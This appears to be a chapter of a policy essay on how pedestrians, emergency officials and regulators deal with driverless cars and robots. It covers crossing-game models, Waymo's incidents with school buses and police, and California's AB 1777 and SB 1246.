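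When nothing favours either side, the balanced solution is for each to go one time in 1,000, so both wait in 99.8 per cent of meetings.

The pedestrian's best choice depends on the chance that the car fails to stop. If being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, crossing is the better choice only when that chance is below 1 in 1,000. If human drivers on a certain street fail to stop one time in 50, crossing is on average 20 times as bad as waiting, and a sensible pedestrian waits even with legal priority. If driverless cars fail to stop one time in 10,000, crossing is only a tenth as bad as waiting, and the same pedestrian can walk out even when the car has legal priority, so a car known always to stop loses priority in practice.

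Impatience raises the acceptable risk. If a long wait costs 5 instead of 1, crossing pays at anything below 1 in 200.

### Millard-Ball's prediction

Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians could act with impunity around cars designed to avoid risk. At present, pedestrians usually let cars go first even when the law is on their side, because a collision would hurt them more and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car removes most of the doubt about whether it will stop. For the passenger, Millard-Ball said, the ride would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

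Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the three outcomes Millard-Ball considered. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might protect traffic with fences and new limits on walking, and pedestrians who broke those rules would bear most of the liability for collisions. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make a pedestrian hesitate and so gets across town faster. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) adds that driverless cars could also exploit one another, cutting in because the other car is sure to brake.

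Arnold (2018), in *Driverless cars on collision course*, compared fencing off the roads to the introduction of jaywalking laws a century earlier. He thought returning public space to walkers and cyclists would make cities healthier and more pleasant. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled pedestrians meeting driverless cars and concluded that cities might need new traffic rules.

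According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball pointed out that pedestrians can exploit driverless cars only if they can recognise them. At the failure rates above, someone who could not tell which cars were driverless would have reason to step out only if more than 95 per cent of the cars on the street were. Waymo's cars, however, carry conspicuous sensors on the roof, which make them easier to recognise and so weaken this protection.

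A car also needs room to stop. At 25 miles an hour, hard braking on a dry road takes about 30 feet, so no software can stop the car in time to avoid someone who steps out from behind a van 15 feet ahead. On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. An adult who counts on a car to stop could also be hit.

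*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, accepts Millard-Ball's worry but rejects most of the remedies. It argues that if cities do nothing, buses and ambulances will get stuck along with the robotaxis. It also argues that automatic fines for pedestrians are politically hopeless while cities are relaxing their jaywalking laws, and that separate lanes would take decades. It argues instead for social disapproval, prompted by a loud alarm or by a remote operator telling the offender over a loudspeaker to step away. E. B. Lefferts used public embarrassment in much the same way in Los Angeles, but he also had police who could make arrests, while a robotaxi company would have to hope that bystanders took its side.

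### Do pedestrians take advantage?

Camara and colleagues (2021) describe trials of driverless minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped whenever anyone stepped in front of them. After watching for a few days, some pedestrians seemed to learn this and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. This supports the idea that people learn how the machines behave, but incidents this infrequent would not bring a city's traffic to a halt.

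Deliberately blocking a driverless car can harm its passengers more than it disrupts traffic. 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo* describes men who blocked a robotaxi with a woman inside. A human driver might have edged forward until the men moved.

Survey results differ on how most people would behave. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more likely to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one. But *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* found that pedestrians were more cautious around automated cars in two of three situations.

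Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023), in *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, surveyed 1,003 people around Philadelphia, where jaywalking is common, and Seattle, where it is rarer. Each person made 12 choices between crossing mid-block and walking to the nearest traffic signal. The hypothetical streets varied in width, speed, traffic and light. None of the cars were driverless for one group, half were for a second group, and all were for a third. The researchers told the second and third groups that driverless cars stop for pedestrians automatically.

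That information seems to have had modest and mixed effects, though it should have encouraged people to step out. The odds of crossing mid-block were 2.2 times as high in light traffic as in heavy traffic when every car was driverless, and twice as high when none were. But each extra lane cut the odds by 48 per cent when every car was driverless, instead of 40 per cent when none were, and poor visibility cut them by 52 per cent instead of 37. People who already jaywalked were the most likely to take advantage. With no driverless cars, those who jaywalked more than eight times a week had about five times the odds of crossing mid-block of those who did so less than three times, and this rose to about ten times with only driverless cars.

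Roughly half the respondents said driverless cars would make them feel less safe on foot, and about 14 per cent said they would feel safer. Distrust may therefore be making people hesitate to cross in front of the cars, and it could fade as people get used to seeing them stop. About a third of respondents who followed the technology closely said they would feel safer.

Few respondents supported the new limits on walking that Millard-Ball feared. Around 16 per cent chose fences or other barriers, and fewer than 15 per cent chose stricter enforcement against jaywalkers. By comparison, just over a third wanted self-driving functions switched off where there were many pedestrians, and about a quarter wanted a 30-mile-an-hour limit for driverless cars on city streets.

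### Robots that stop for everyone

A robot can get stuck even when nobody is trying to block it. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. To plan a path, a robot's software predicts where each person nearby will be in the next few seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 feet in three seconds. If the software treats every direction as possible, it must keep the robot out of a 28-foot-wide circle around that person, and a few such circles would cover a wide sidewalk. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". The software can't find a path that is sure to stay clear, so the robot stops.

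To get a robot through a dense crowd, its planner has to predict how people will respond to the robot's own movements. People get through crowds because others shift a little as they approach, so the gap opens only once someone starts moving. A planner that predicted exactly where everyone would walk if the robot were not there might still find no gap wide enough for it.

Trautman and Krause's method assumed that people and robots cooperate to make a path, as *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) explains. The method works only if the person notices the robot and can move, and a wheelchair user on a curb ramp may be unable to move.

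Other planners try to keep the robot from freezing or getting in people's way. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the zones where this would happen and steers the robot around them. In difficult tests, it cut freezing by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods. Another approach, for narrow passages, makes the robot wait out of the way while a person goes through. A delivery robot programmed like this would wait beside a curb ramp instead of on it, which is what Emily Ackerman needed in Pittsburgh.

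Stopping can also confuse people. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots in a large European airport. When a robot halted suddenly, people nearby sometimes halted too, unsure whether to go or let it pass. Brown had earlier found the same problem with driverless cars, some of which seemed to wait for another car, then moved off just as it did. In the crossing game, this is the outcome in which both sides lose time waiting and neither gets through.

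### A vehicle that does not always give way

Some engineers would solve both problems by having the vehicle sometimes not yield. In a model called Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach each other in short turns, each choosing to go fast or slow every turn. The model measures all losses in seconds of time. As the two get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, but neither is ever certain to. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first.

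Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at less than half a mile an hour, and the volunteers had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of the 572 recorded moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. This figure is a poor guide to who would go first on a street, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to keep the outcome close. The results on when the volunteers slowed down are more useful. Hardly any had slowed when they were 13 feet from the crossing point, but almost all would have done so by the time they reached it if the vehicle had not slowed first. The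 model predicted this pattern closely.

The volunteers behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds, while the vehicle's software was set to treat it as a loss of 100 seconds. They knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it, and they behaved as Millard-Ball had predicted. Soni and Fox suggest that they were avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close, as well as a collision. Three times the person on board had to make an emergency stop, and each time the volunteer admitted to testing that person on purpose.

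If discomfort is enough to make people wait, a vehicle could claim its turn without hitting anyone. The threat of collisions would be unacceptable on a public street. Lorinc reports in the magazine *Western City* that Waymo was making almost 300,000 trips a week in California by March 2026. If one pedestrian stepped out per trip and the cars failed to stop one time in 1,000, they would hit almost 300 people a week. Near misses would do far less harm, but they would most affect people who cannot jump back.

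### Who steps aside for a delivery robot

American statutes mostly require delivery robots to yield to pedestrians, but in practice pedestrians can end up yielding to the robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking beside delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul. South Korea had exempted the robots from some traffic rules, and people in both districts had been used to them for more than a year. People consistently gave way. The robots rarely moved to avoid anyone, and they sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice that politely asked people to let them pass.

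The crossing game helps explain this. Waiting for a slow robot to move may take much longer than stepping around it, so a robot that reliably keeps going gets priority regardless of the rules. But people can only yield to a robot they notice. In the busier district, many walked quickly with a phone in their hand and never looked down at a machine that barely reached their knees, which led to repeated near-collisions. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, and two districts of one city cannot show how people behave elsewhere.

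Some people help robots as well as stepping aside for them. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study, recorded 29 times in 15.5 hours when passersby helped a robot that was unsure what to do. This happened about once for every 200 people who passed on a quiet campus sidewalk, but only about once for every 930 on a busy path.

### Lights and signs on the outside

Engineers have tried to make up for the missing driver with lights, words or symbols on the outside of the car. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), people trusted a fully driverless car more, and crossed in front of it earlier and more confidently, when it had such a display. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reviews research in which displays were particularly useful when a car was moving slowly or it was unclear what the car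 would do, and proposes showing a message only when one is needed.

Displays on cars can mislead pedestrians when more than one car is present. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed a simulated four-lane street. Some cars had no display, some showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), and some showed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). People misjudged the crossing mainly when a car in another lane signalled that it was giving way. They could take its message as permission to cross the whole road, although it applied to only one lane.

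"Walk" and "Stop" caused more of these mistakes, while "Braking" and "Driving" took more attention and mental effort to read. All 45 participants were between 20 and 28, and 35 of them studied or worked in transport. Older people and people who know less about traffic might find the signs even harder.

### One setting for a whole fleet

Waymo's cars did not always give way to pedestrians, despite their reputation for extreme caution. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. He took one step off the curb and then stood still to see what they would do. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said that its software looks for "signals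 of pedestrian intent", such as forward movement, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't.

Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Waymo's approach also tends to confirm its own predictions, because a pedestrian who waits to see whether the car will stop looks like someone who does not intend to cross.

Waymo has made its cars bolder on purpose. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco, and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic. Marc Schreiber, a resident, was crossing in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. He guessed that the company had changed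 the programming. William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw another Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable.

This view has some merit, because a car that hesitates at every corner holds up the bus behind it, and nobody can tell when it will go. There is no sign in the company's safety figures that the bolder driving has increased the number of serious crashes. In Bindley's article, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction. But crash figures don't measure how often someone with legal priority now steps back to let a robotaxi pass.

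Waymo can change who goes first throughout its fleet with a software update, whereas a human driver who becomes less patient affects only the people that driver meets. By August 2026 the company was in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If one trip in ten involved a close contest with a pedestrian, a new setting could affect some 30,000 encounters a week in California alone. A company can take priority away from pedestrians without the council vote and publicity campaign that it took to restrict where people could cross in downtown Los Angeles in 1925. It could also give priority back just as quickly by making all its cars stop for anyone waiting at a crosswalk, which no police force has managed with human drivers.

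Pedestrians go by what they learned before the update. Suppose someone has seen that the cars almost always stop and has got used to stepping out. If a new setting raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, that person's average loss from crossing is now 2, twice the loss from waiting. Unless the company announces the change, people can learn of it only as Schreiber did, from how a car moves while they are in front of it.

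## Whether driverless cars obey police, firefighters and school buses

Most people who meet a driverless car have to guess whether it will let them go first, but police officers, emergency crews and school bus drivers are not supposed to have to. A police officer's hand signal overrides a traffic light because the officer can see a crash around the corner that the engineer who timed the light could not have foreseen. Drivers make way for an ambulance with its siren on, since a few seconds' delay for each of them can save minutes for the patient. School buses stop traffic because young children may run into the road without looking. American drivers must stop, usually in both directions, while a bus's red lights are flashing, which gives the bus driver limited authority to direct traffic.

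### A street closed by a fire

Suppose a house is burning. A fire engine blocks one lane of the street and a hose lies across the other. A firefighter at the corner is waving traffic into a side street when a driverless car arrives with a passenger.

The software first has to recognise an emergency scene. A fire engine with flashing lights is easy to detect, but a flat hose on wet asphalt is harder. The software then has to identify who is in charge. A firefighter's helmet and coat help, but an anxious neighbour may also be standing in the road and waving. Gestures can be ambiguous too. A raised palm nearly always means stop, but a sweep of the arm can mean "come past me" or "go down there", and a human driver tells which from where the firefighter is standing and looking.

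Obeying the firefighter may require a maneuver that the software normally rules out, such as reversing out of the street or crossing a solid line. A van that has pulled up behind the car may also make it impossible to obey for a while. If the software cannot find a safe way to comply, the car should stop clear of the hose and request help from a remote operator, whom the firefighter can also talk to through the car. This takes time that a fire crew may not have, and the car is an obstacle while they wait.

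A mistake at any of these stages can leave firefighters with a car in their way that won't move. In 2023 San Francisco's police and fire departments complained that robotaxis had interfered with emergency operations many times, according to American Police Beat's *San Francisco votes to expand autonomous vehicle services* (2023). The state had little data of its own to compare with those complaints. Until the April 2026 rules, the DMV learned of stuck robotaxis only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's briefing.

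Companies must now report every "immobilization" and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an active emergency or stopped on rail tracks. But a car counts as immobilized only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice, the company does not have to report the incident as an immobilization.

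### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. A school bus ought to be easier for a driverless car to handle than a fire, because it is large and yellow and its flashing red lights have only one meaning.

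Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo traced such incidents partly to a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. This suggests that the software usually recognised the bus but let the car leave too soon.

Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. In November the district told Waymo that it had documented 19 violations. Five had happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. The company released another update on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Some or all of the five violations may have happened before that update, so they are weak evidence that it failed.

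The violations continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem. On 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. The recall was a software update, and Waymo also tested its software on the district's own buses that month. By the middle of January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), or 23 according to Education Week (2026). At least two of these violations, on 12 and 14 January, happened after both the November update and the recall, and one of them involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

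The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district repeated the request in January, which suggests that Waymo had not agreed. The district could only ask, although its bus drivers could legally stop any car on the street. In Atlanta, where schools recorded nine violations from May 2025, the district urged its bus drivers to be extra careful.

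Waymo's comparison with human drivers may still be right. People pass school buses illegally too, and it is hard to judge 24 violations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Bus cameras could provide that figure if the district also counted the cars that stopped properly. But the comparison does not excuse a repeated software fault that Waymo can correct in every car at once.

### Too many calls for help

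In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused a power cut that affected about 30 per cent of San Francisco. California drivers must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign and take turns, but many of Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote help. Waymo's cars stopped almost 1,600 times during the power cut. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, and a single car could have stopped several times.

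Driverless cars had to be retrieved at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews handled at least two of those retrievals. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its replies, both to the cars and to officials calling its hotline. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would have more capacity or how many remote operators it had for each car. Because that last figure is missing, this example of how quickly delays can build uses invented numbers. If 40 operators each need two minutes to help a car, they can help 20 cars a minute. If 30 cars a minute ask for help,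 the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait half an hour.

Waymo said it had adjusted its software, trained its hotline staff further and started sorting problems by urgency. It also accepted San Francisco's point that emergency crews should not have to move its cars. In Nashville, too, a police officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking a downtown junction, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

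### A moving roadblock on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers set up a "traffic break" to clear debris from Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic behind them and hold it back until the road is safe. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped traffic and tried to get past.

Accounts differ on how it did so. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a car trying to speed past in the fast lane. According to Brian Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, it edged towards a gap and hesitated. Several officers blocked it with their patrol cars, and it eventually returned to the line. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

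Traffic breaks are difficult for software because police give the order by how they drive their patrol cars. They don't use hand signals, and there may be no cone or sign. A human driver who has never seen a traffic break can still guess that police cars spread across a freeway are there to hold everyone back. The Waymo may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. Barmann wondered whether its software recognised police only when their lights were flashing.

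Waymo had returned to California's freeways only that summer, after a two-month pause, with software that it said included "advanced scene recognition". When the DMV barred the company from freeways again, it cited the traffic break and the cars that had entered a construction zone. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle emergency scenes and construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

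On 14 September, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution asking state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Trevellyan noted in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) that the vote followed months of headlines about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The council could only make a request, as a 2024 bill that would have required local permission for driverless passenger services had died in a committee of the state Assembly.

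### What officials can now demand in California

In 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They had no driver to ticket, and wrote that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", according to AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. They reported the fault to the company instead.

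The legislature had already passed AB 1777 to deal with this, in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The law's main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. FindLaw reprints its section on emergencies.

| Tool | What an official can do | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Report a traffic violation | Send the notice to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the driving was dangerous |
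| Emergency telephone line | Call about any car in the fleet | Have a remote operator answer | 30 seconds |
| Voice link in the car | Speak to the company from beside the car | Connect the official to a remote operator | 30 seconds |
| Manual override, if fitted | Move the car or immobilise it | Give access and training | None |
| Emergency geofencing message | Name an area that cars must leave or avoid | Send that direction to its fleet | Two minutes |

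The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, and either let the official move it or make it move as the official directs. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit, or extend where and when its cars can operate, unless the company certifies that it meets these requirements.

The notice of noncompliance is weaker than an ordinary ticket. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has to pass it on to the DMV. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, police need not send the DMV a copy, and there is no set penalty. The briefing dates the notices from January 2026, but Covington and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* both give 1 July. According to KTVU, repeated or severe violations can lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit. The office of Assemblymember Ting, who wrote the law,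 argued in 2024 that enough notices would help the DMV decide when to adjust a permit.

That is a reasonable aim, since a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect Waymo, while a limit on its fleet would. But the DMV relies on the company under suspicion to pass on the notices. If the company loses one, the DMV may never find out, and it may not even know how many notices officers have written. The traffic break on Interstate 280, four months after the notices became available, looked like an obvious occasion for one, but no one reported that officers had issued any.

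A geofencing message also doesn't guarantee that cars will leave or avoid an area within two minutes. When the California DMV announced the rules, it said that cars inside a closed area must leave and no others may enter. AB 1777 only requires the company to send its cars, within two minutes, a direction to leave or avoid the area. The draft regulations went further, but the department changed them to match the law after receiving objections, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes, so one only a few streets away can reach the fire before the company has to send anything. Until the direction arrives, whether the car keeps clear depends on what it detects itself.

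Officials must also sign up before they can use the system. The company then has 30 business days, about six weeks, to give them the information they need, so a fire department that hasn't already signed up cannot close a street this way during a fire. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 1777* describes an earlier version of the bill, which required officials to tell the company when the scene was clear. Now they set a duration at the start and can extend it. The closure ends on its own, so a busy fire chief has to remember to extend it if the fire outlasts the estimate.

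None of these tools would have fixed the shortage of remote operators during the power cut. A second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), will address such shortages from 1 July 2028. Companies will need enough capacity to help the largest number of cars that may need remote assistance at once. They will also have to send a technician immediately when emergency officials ask, and warn dispatchers when a failure affects the whole fleet. City attorneys will be able to sue for civil penalties, and the DMV will publish summary figures on response times.

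The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, analyzing an earlier version of the bill in *SB 1246* (2026), found the main demands reasonable but thought some details might backfire. That version defined a fleetwide emergency so broadly that a fault in a few cars could qualify, and minor warnings might have overwhelmed dispatchers. It also required technicians to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians, although a small local towing firm might arrive sooner. Companies would have faced penalties when a car obstructed an emergency for more than 30 minutes, which would have covered the San Francisco ambulance delayed for 40 minutes but not one delayed for 20.

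### Who is waving?

In 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that anyone could stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes how the group used this to protest against the spread of the cars. A cone usually means that someone with authority has closed part of the road, and drivers rarely ask who put it there, but a human driver who found one on the hood would get out and remove it.

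Gestures raise the same problem. Any passer-by can stop a car that obeys anyone who holds up a hand, but a car that requires proof of authority may drive past a real officer if it fails to recognise the uniform in the rain.

Even accurate recognition software can obey many people with no authority, because most people who wave at cars are not officers. Suppose 10,000 people signal to a company's cars to stop, and only 100 of them are police or firefighters. The rest are hailing a taxi, greeting a friend or playing a prank. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the officials, and mistakes only 1 per cent of the others for officials, will obey 99 officials and 99 other people. If engineers make it stricter, so that it accepts only one unauthorised person in 1,000 but recognises only 90 per cent of officials, it will obey about ten people it should not. It will also ignore ten real officials,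 one of whom might be warning of a danger such as a collapsed bridge.

Any setting will leave a driverless car sometimes obeying people without authority or ignoring people who have it, but the car does not need the same proof for every order. Stopping for someone without authority usually delays it by a few seconds, while driving through a red light or into a closed street because that person signalled it to could kill someone. It would therefore be sensible for the car to stop for almost anyone who clearly signals it to, and to require much better evidence before doing something the traffic rules forbid. For orders that fall between these two cases, it could consult a remote operator.

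This rule also has drawbacks. Stopping is dangerous on a freeway, and it can expose passengers to harassment. The men who trapped a woman in a robotaxi by standing in front of it began harassing her within a few seconds. The rule also depends on remote operators, who may be hardest to reach in the kind of emergency that brings officers into the street.

Britain's 1865 law on steam engines avoided much of this difficulty. Anyone with a horse could stop an engine by raising a hand. The horse was proof that was hard to fake, and the driver could see why he had to stop. California's definition is much looser. Under AB 1777 an emergency response official "includes, but is not limited to" dispatchers, police and first responders, and SB 1246 will add traffic control and parking enforcement staff. The wider definition makes sense because these are often the people standing beside a stalled car,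 but it also means companies have to recognise more kinds of uniform and verify more callers.

### Should police have a stop button?

Police and fire departments could send driverless cars digitally signed orders. The car or its company would check the signature to confirm who sent the order, so the car would not have to interpret a gesture. Such a message works in smoke and darkness and can reach cars still a mile away. On Interstate 280, officers could have announced the traffic break to every driverless car behind them instead of swerving to block one.

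California's geofencing message is a cautious version of this because it goes to the company, which directs its own cars. The law allows officials to use "commonly available communication methods", so the message need not be a signed digital command. The section sets no standard for checking who sent the message, but the weeks allowed for signing up give both sides time to agree on one.

A command sent directly to the cars would be faster but more dangerous if misused. California has hundreds of police and fire departments, and each would need a way to sign its messages. A cone stops one car, but someone who stole a department's signing key might stop every driverless car in a city, including those in front of ambulances. Short-lived keys that work only within a department's own area would limit the damage but make mutual aid between neighbouring fire departments harder.

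Real officials can also abuse this power. A police chief might close the streets around a lawful demonstration, and people who depend on robotaxis could not get there or leave. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A march announced weeks ahead should not qualify. But the company has two minutes to act on a message, which is too little time to dispute it, and the section contains no penalty for an official who misuses the power.

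Stopping a single occupied car raises a further objection, because under American constitutional law a traffic stop detains the passengers as well as the driver. An officer with a stop button could detain a passenger from a desk, without the passenger knowing who had stopped the car or why. Companies can already stop their own cars. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that two teenagers in California were drinking and shooting gel beads from a Waymo that year when the company stopped it and called the San Mateo police, who detained them. Few people would object to that stop, but the case is harder when the police merely want to question a passenger and the company has no complaint of its own.

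The power to stop a driverless car is more sensitive because the car films the street around it and its company knows where each passenger got in and out. If officers could stop a car and collect its data with one command, they would learn about the passenger and everyone the car had passed. The DMV may ask a company for video from the start of a traffic stop and data on the car's speed and steering, but the emergency section of AB 1777 gives police no right to recordings. They would have to ask the company or go to court.

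The power to stop a car is worth keeping separate from the power to search its footage, because stopping a car to protect a fire crew can't wait for a judge's approval, while a search usually can. Recordings can also protect the public from the police by showing whether there was an emergency. A log of each command, with the officer's name, the time and the reason, would do the same without revealing who was in the car.

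For now, California relies mainly on company staff to handle officials' instructions to the cars. A remote operator can ask who is calling and refuse an absurd order, which a signature check cannot do. But a car going 65 miles an hour on a freeway travels more than half a mile in the 30 seconds the company has to answer, and one of San Francisco's calls during the power cut waited far longer.

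## What carries over to AI agents

A driverless car is one kind of AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions. Other agents with bodies include humanoid robots, security robots and the drones that police forces send to emergencies. Robots use streets that already have rules, most of them written for people and vehicles. The remaining agents exist only as software and meet people in shared digital places, mainly websites, that feel public but mostly belong to companies.

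### Robots in police uniform

Robots that tell people what to do are already at work in China. On 1 May 2026 the traffic police in Hangzhou put 15 on duty around West Lake, according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. They are 1.88 metres tall and roll on wheels. The Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes them wearing black police caps and fluorescent vests. The robots look for riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and warn them aloud. They also move their arms in time with the traffic lights.

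SUPCON Information, which makes these robots, told Reuters that nearly 50 of them were working in about eight cities by August (CP24, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026). Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that a humanoid directs traffic at a Shenzhen junction with no human officer there. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) calls two others "auxiliary police officers".

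The Hangzhou robots cannot fine or detain anyone. If a person ignores three reminders, the robot records the violation and passes it on, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. A human officer then decides what to do. The Next Web explains that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not to equipment.

SUPCON says the 15 robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August, or roughly 100 a day each, and had helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify these claims. The company puts the robots' accuracy at above 95 per cent. An error rate of 5 per cent would mean about 8,500 mistaken warnings. A mistaken warning does little harm, but a mistaken fine would do more, which is a good reason to leave penalties to people. The police have not said how many of the robots' reports led to a penalty, so it is hard to know whether ignoring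 a robot has any consequences.

*Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 legal study, sorts the work of police robots into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. Drones do much of the first response work. Police in Chula Vista, California, have flown them to emergency calls since 2018, often to view the scene before officers arrive. An officer can give orders through a drone's loudspeaker, but the drone doesn't get the priority an ambulance does. If it flies under Part 107, it must yield to every crewed aircraft, even on its way to an emergency.

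In the United States, robots that could use force have met the most resistance. San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy in 2022 that would have let police use robots to kill, then reversed it a week later after protests, as Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022) reports. New York's police also withdrew a harmless patrol robot from the Times Square subway station in early 2024, after a trial of a few months in which officers had to accompany it.

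Humanoids without a police role have mostly appeared in public before there were any rules about them. One made pedestrians stop in Manhattan in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026). Delivery robot statutes cover machines that carry goods, so they generally don't apply to a humanoid that is just walking. Its owner has only the duty of reasonable care that *Macomber v. Nichols* applied to the threshing engine.

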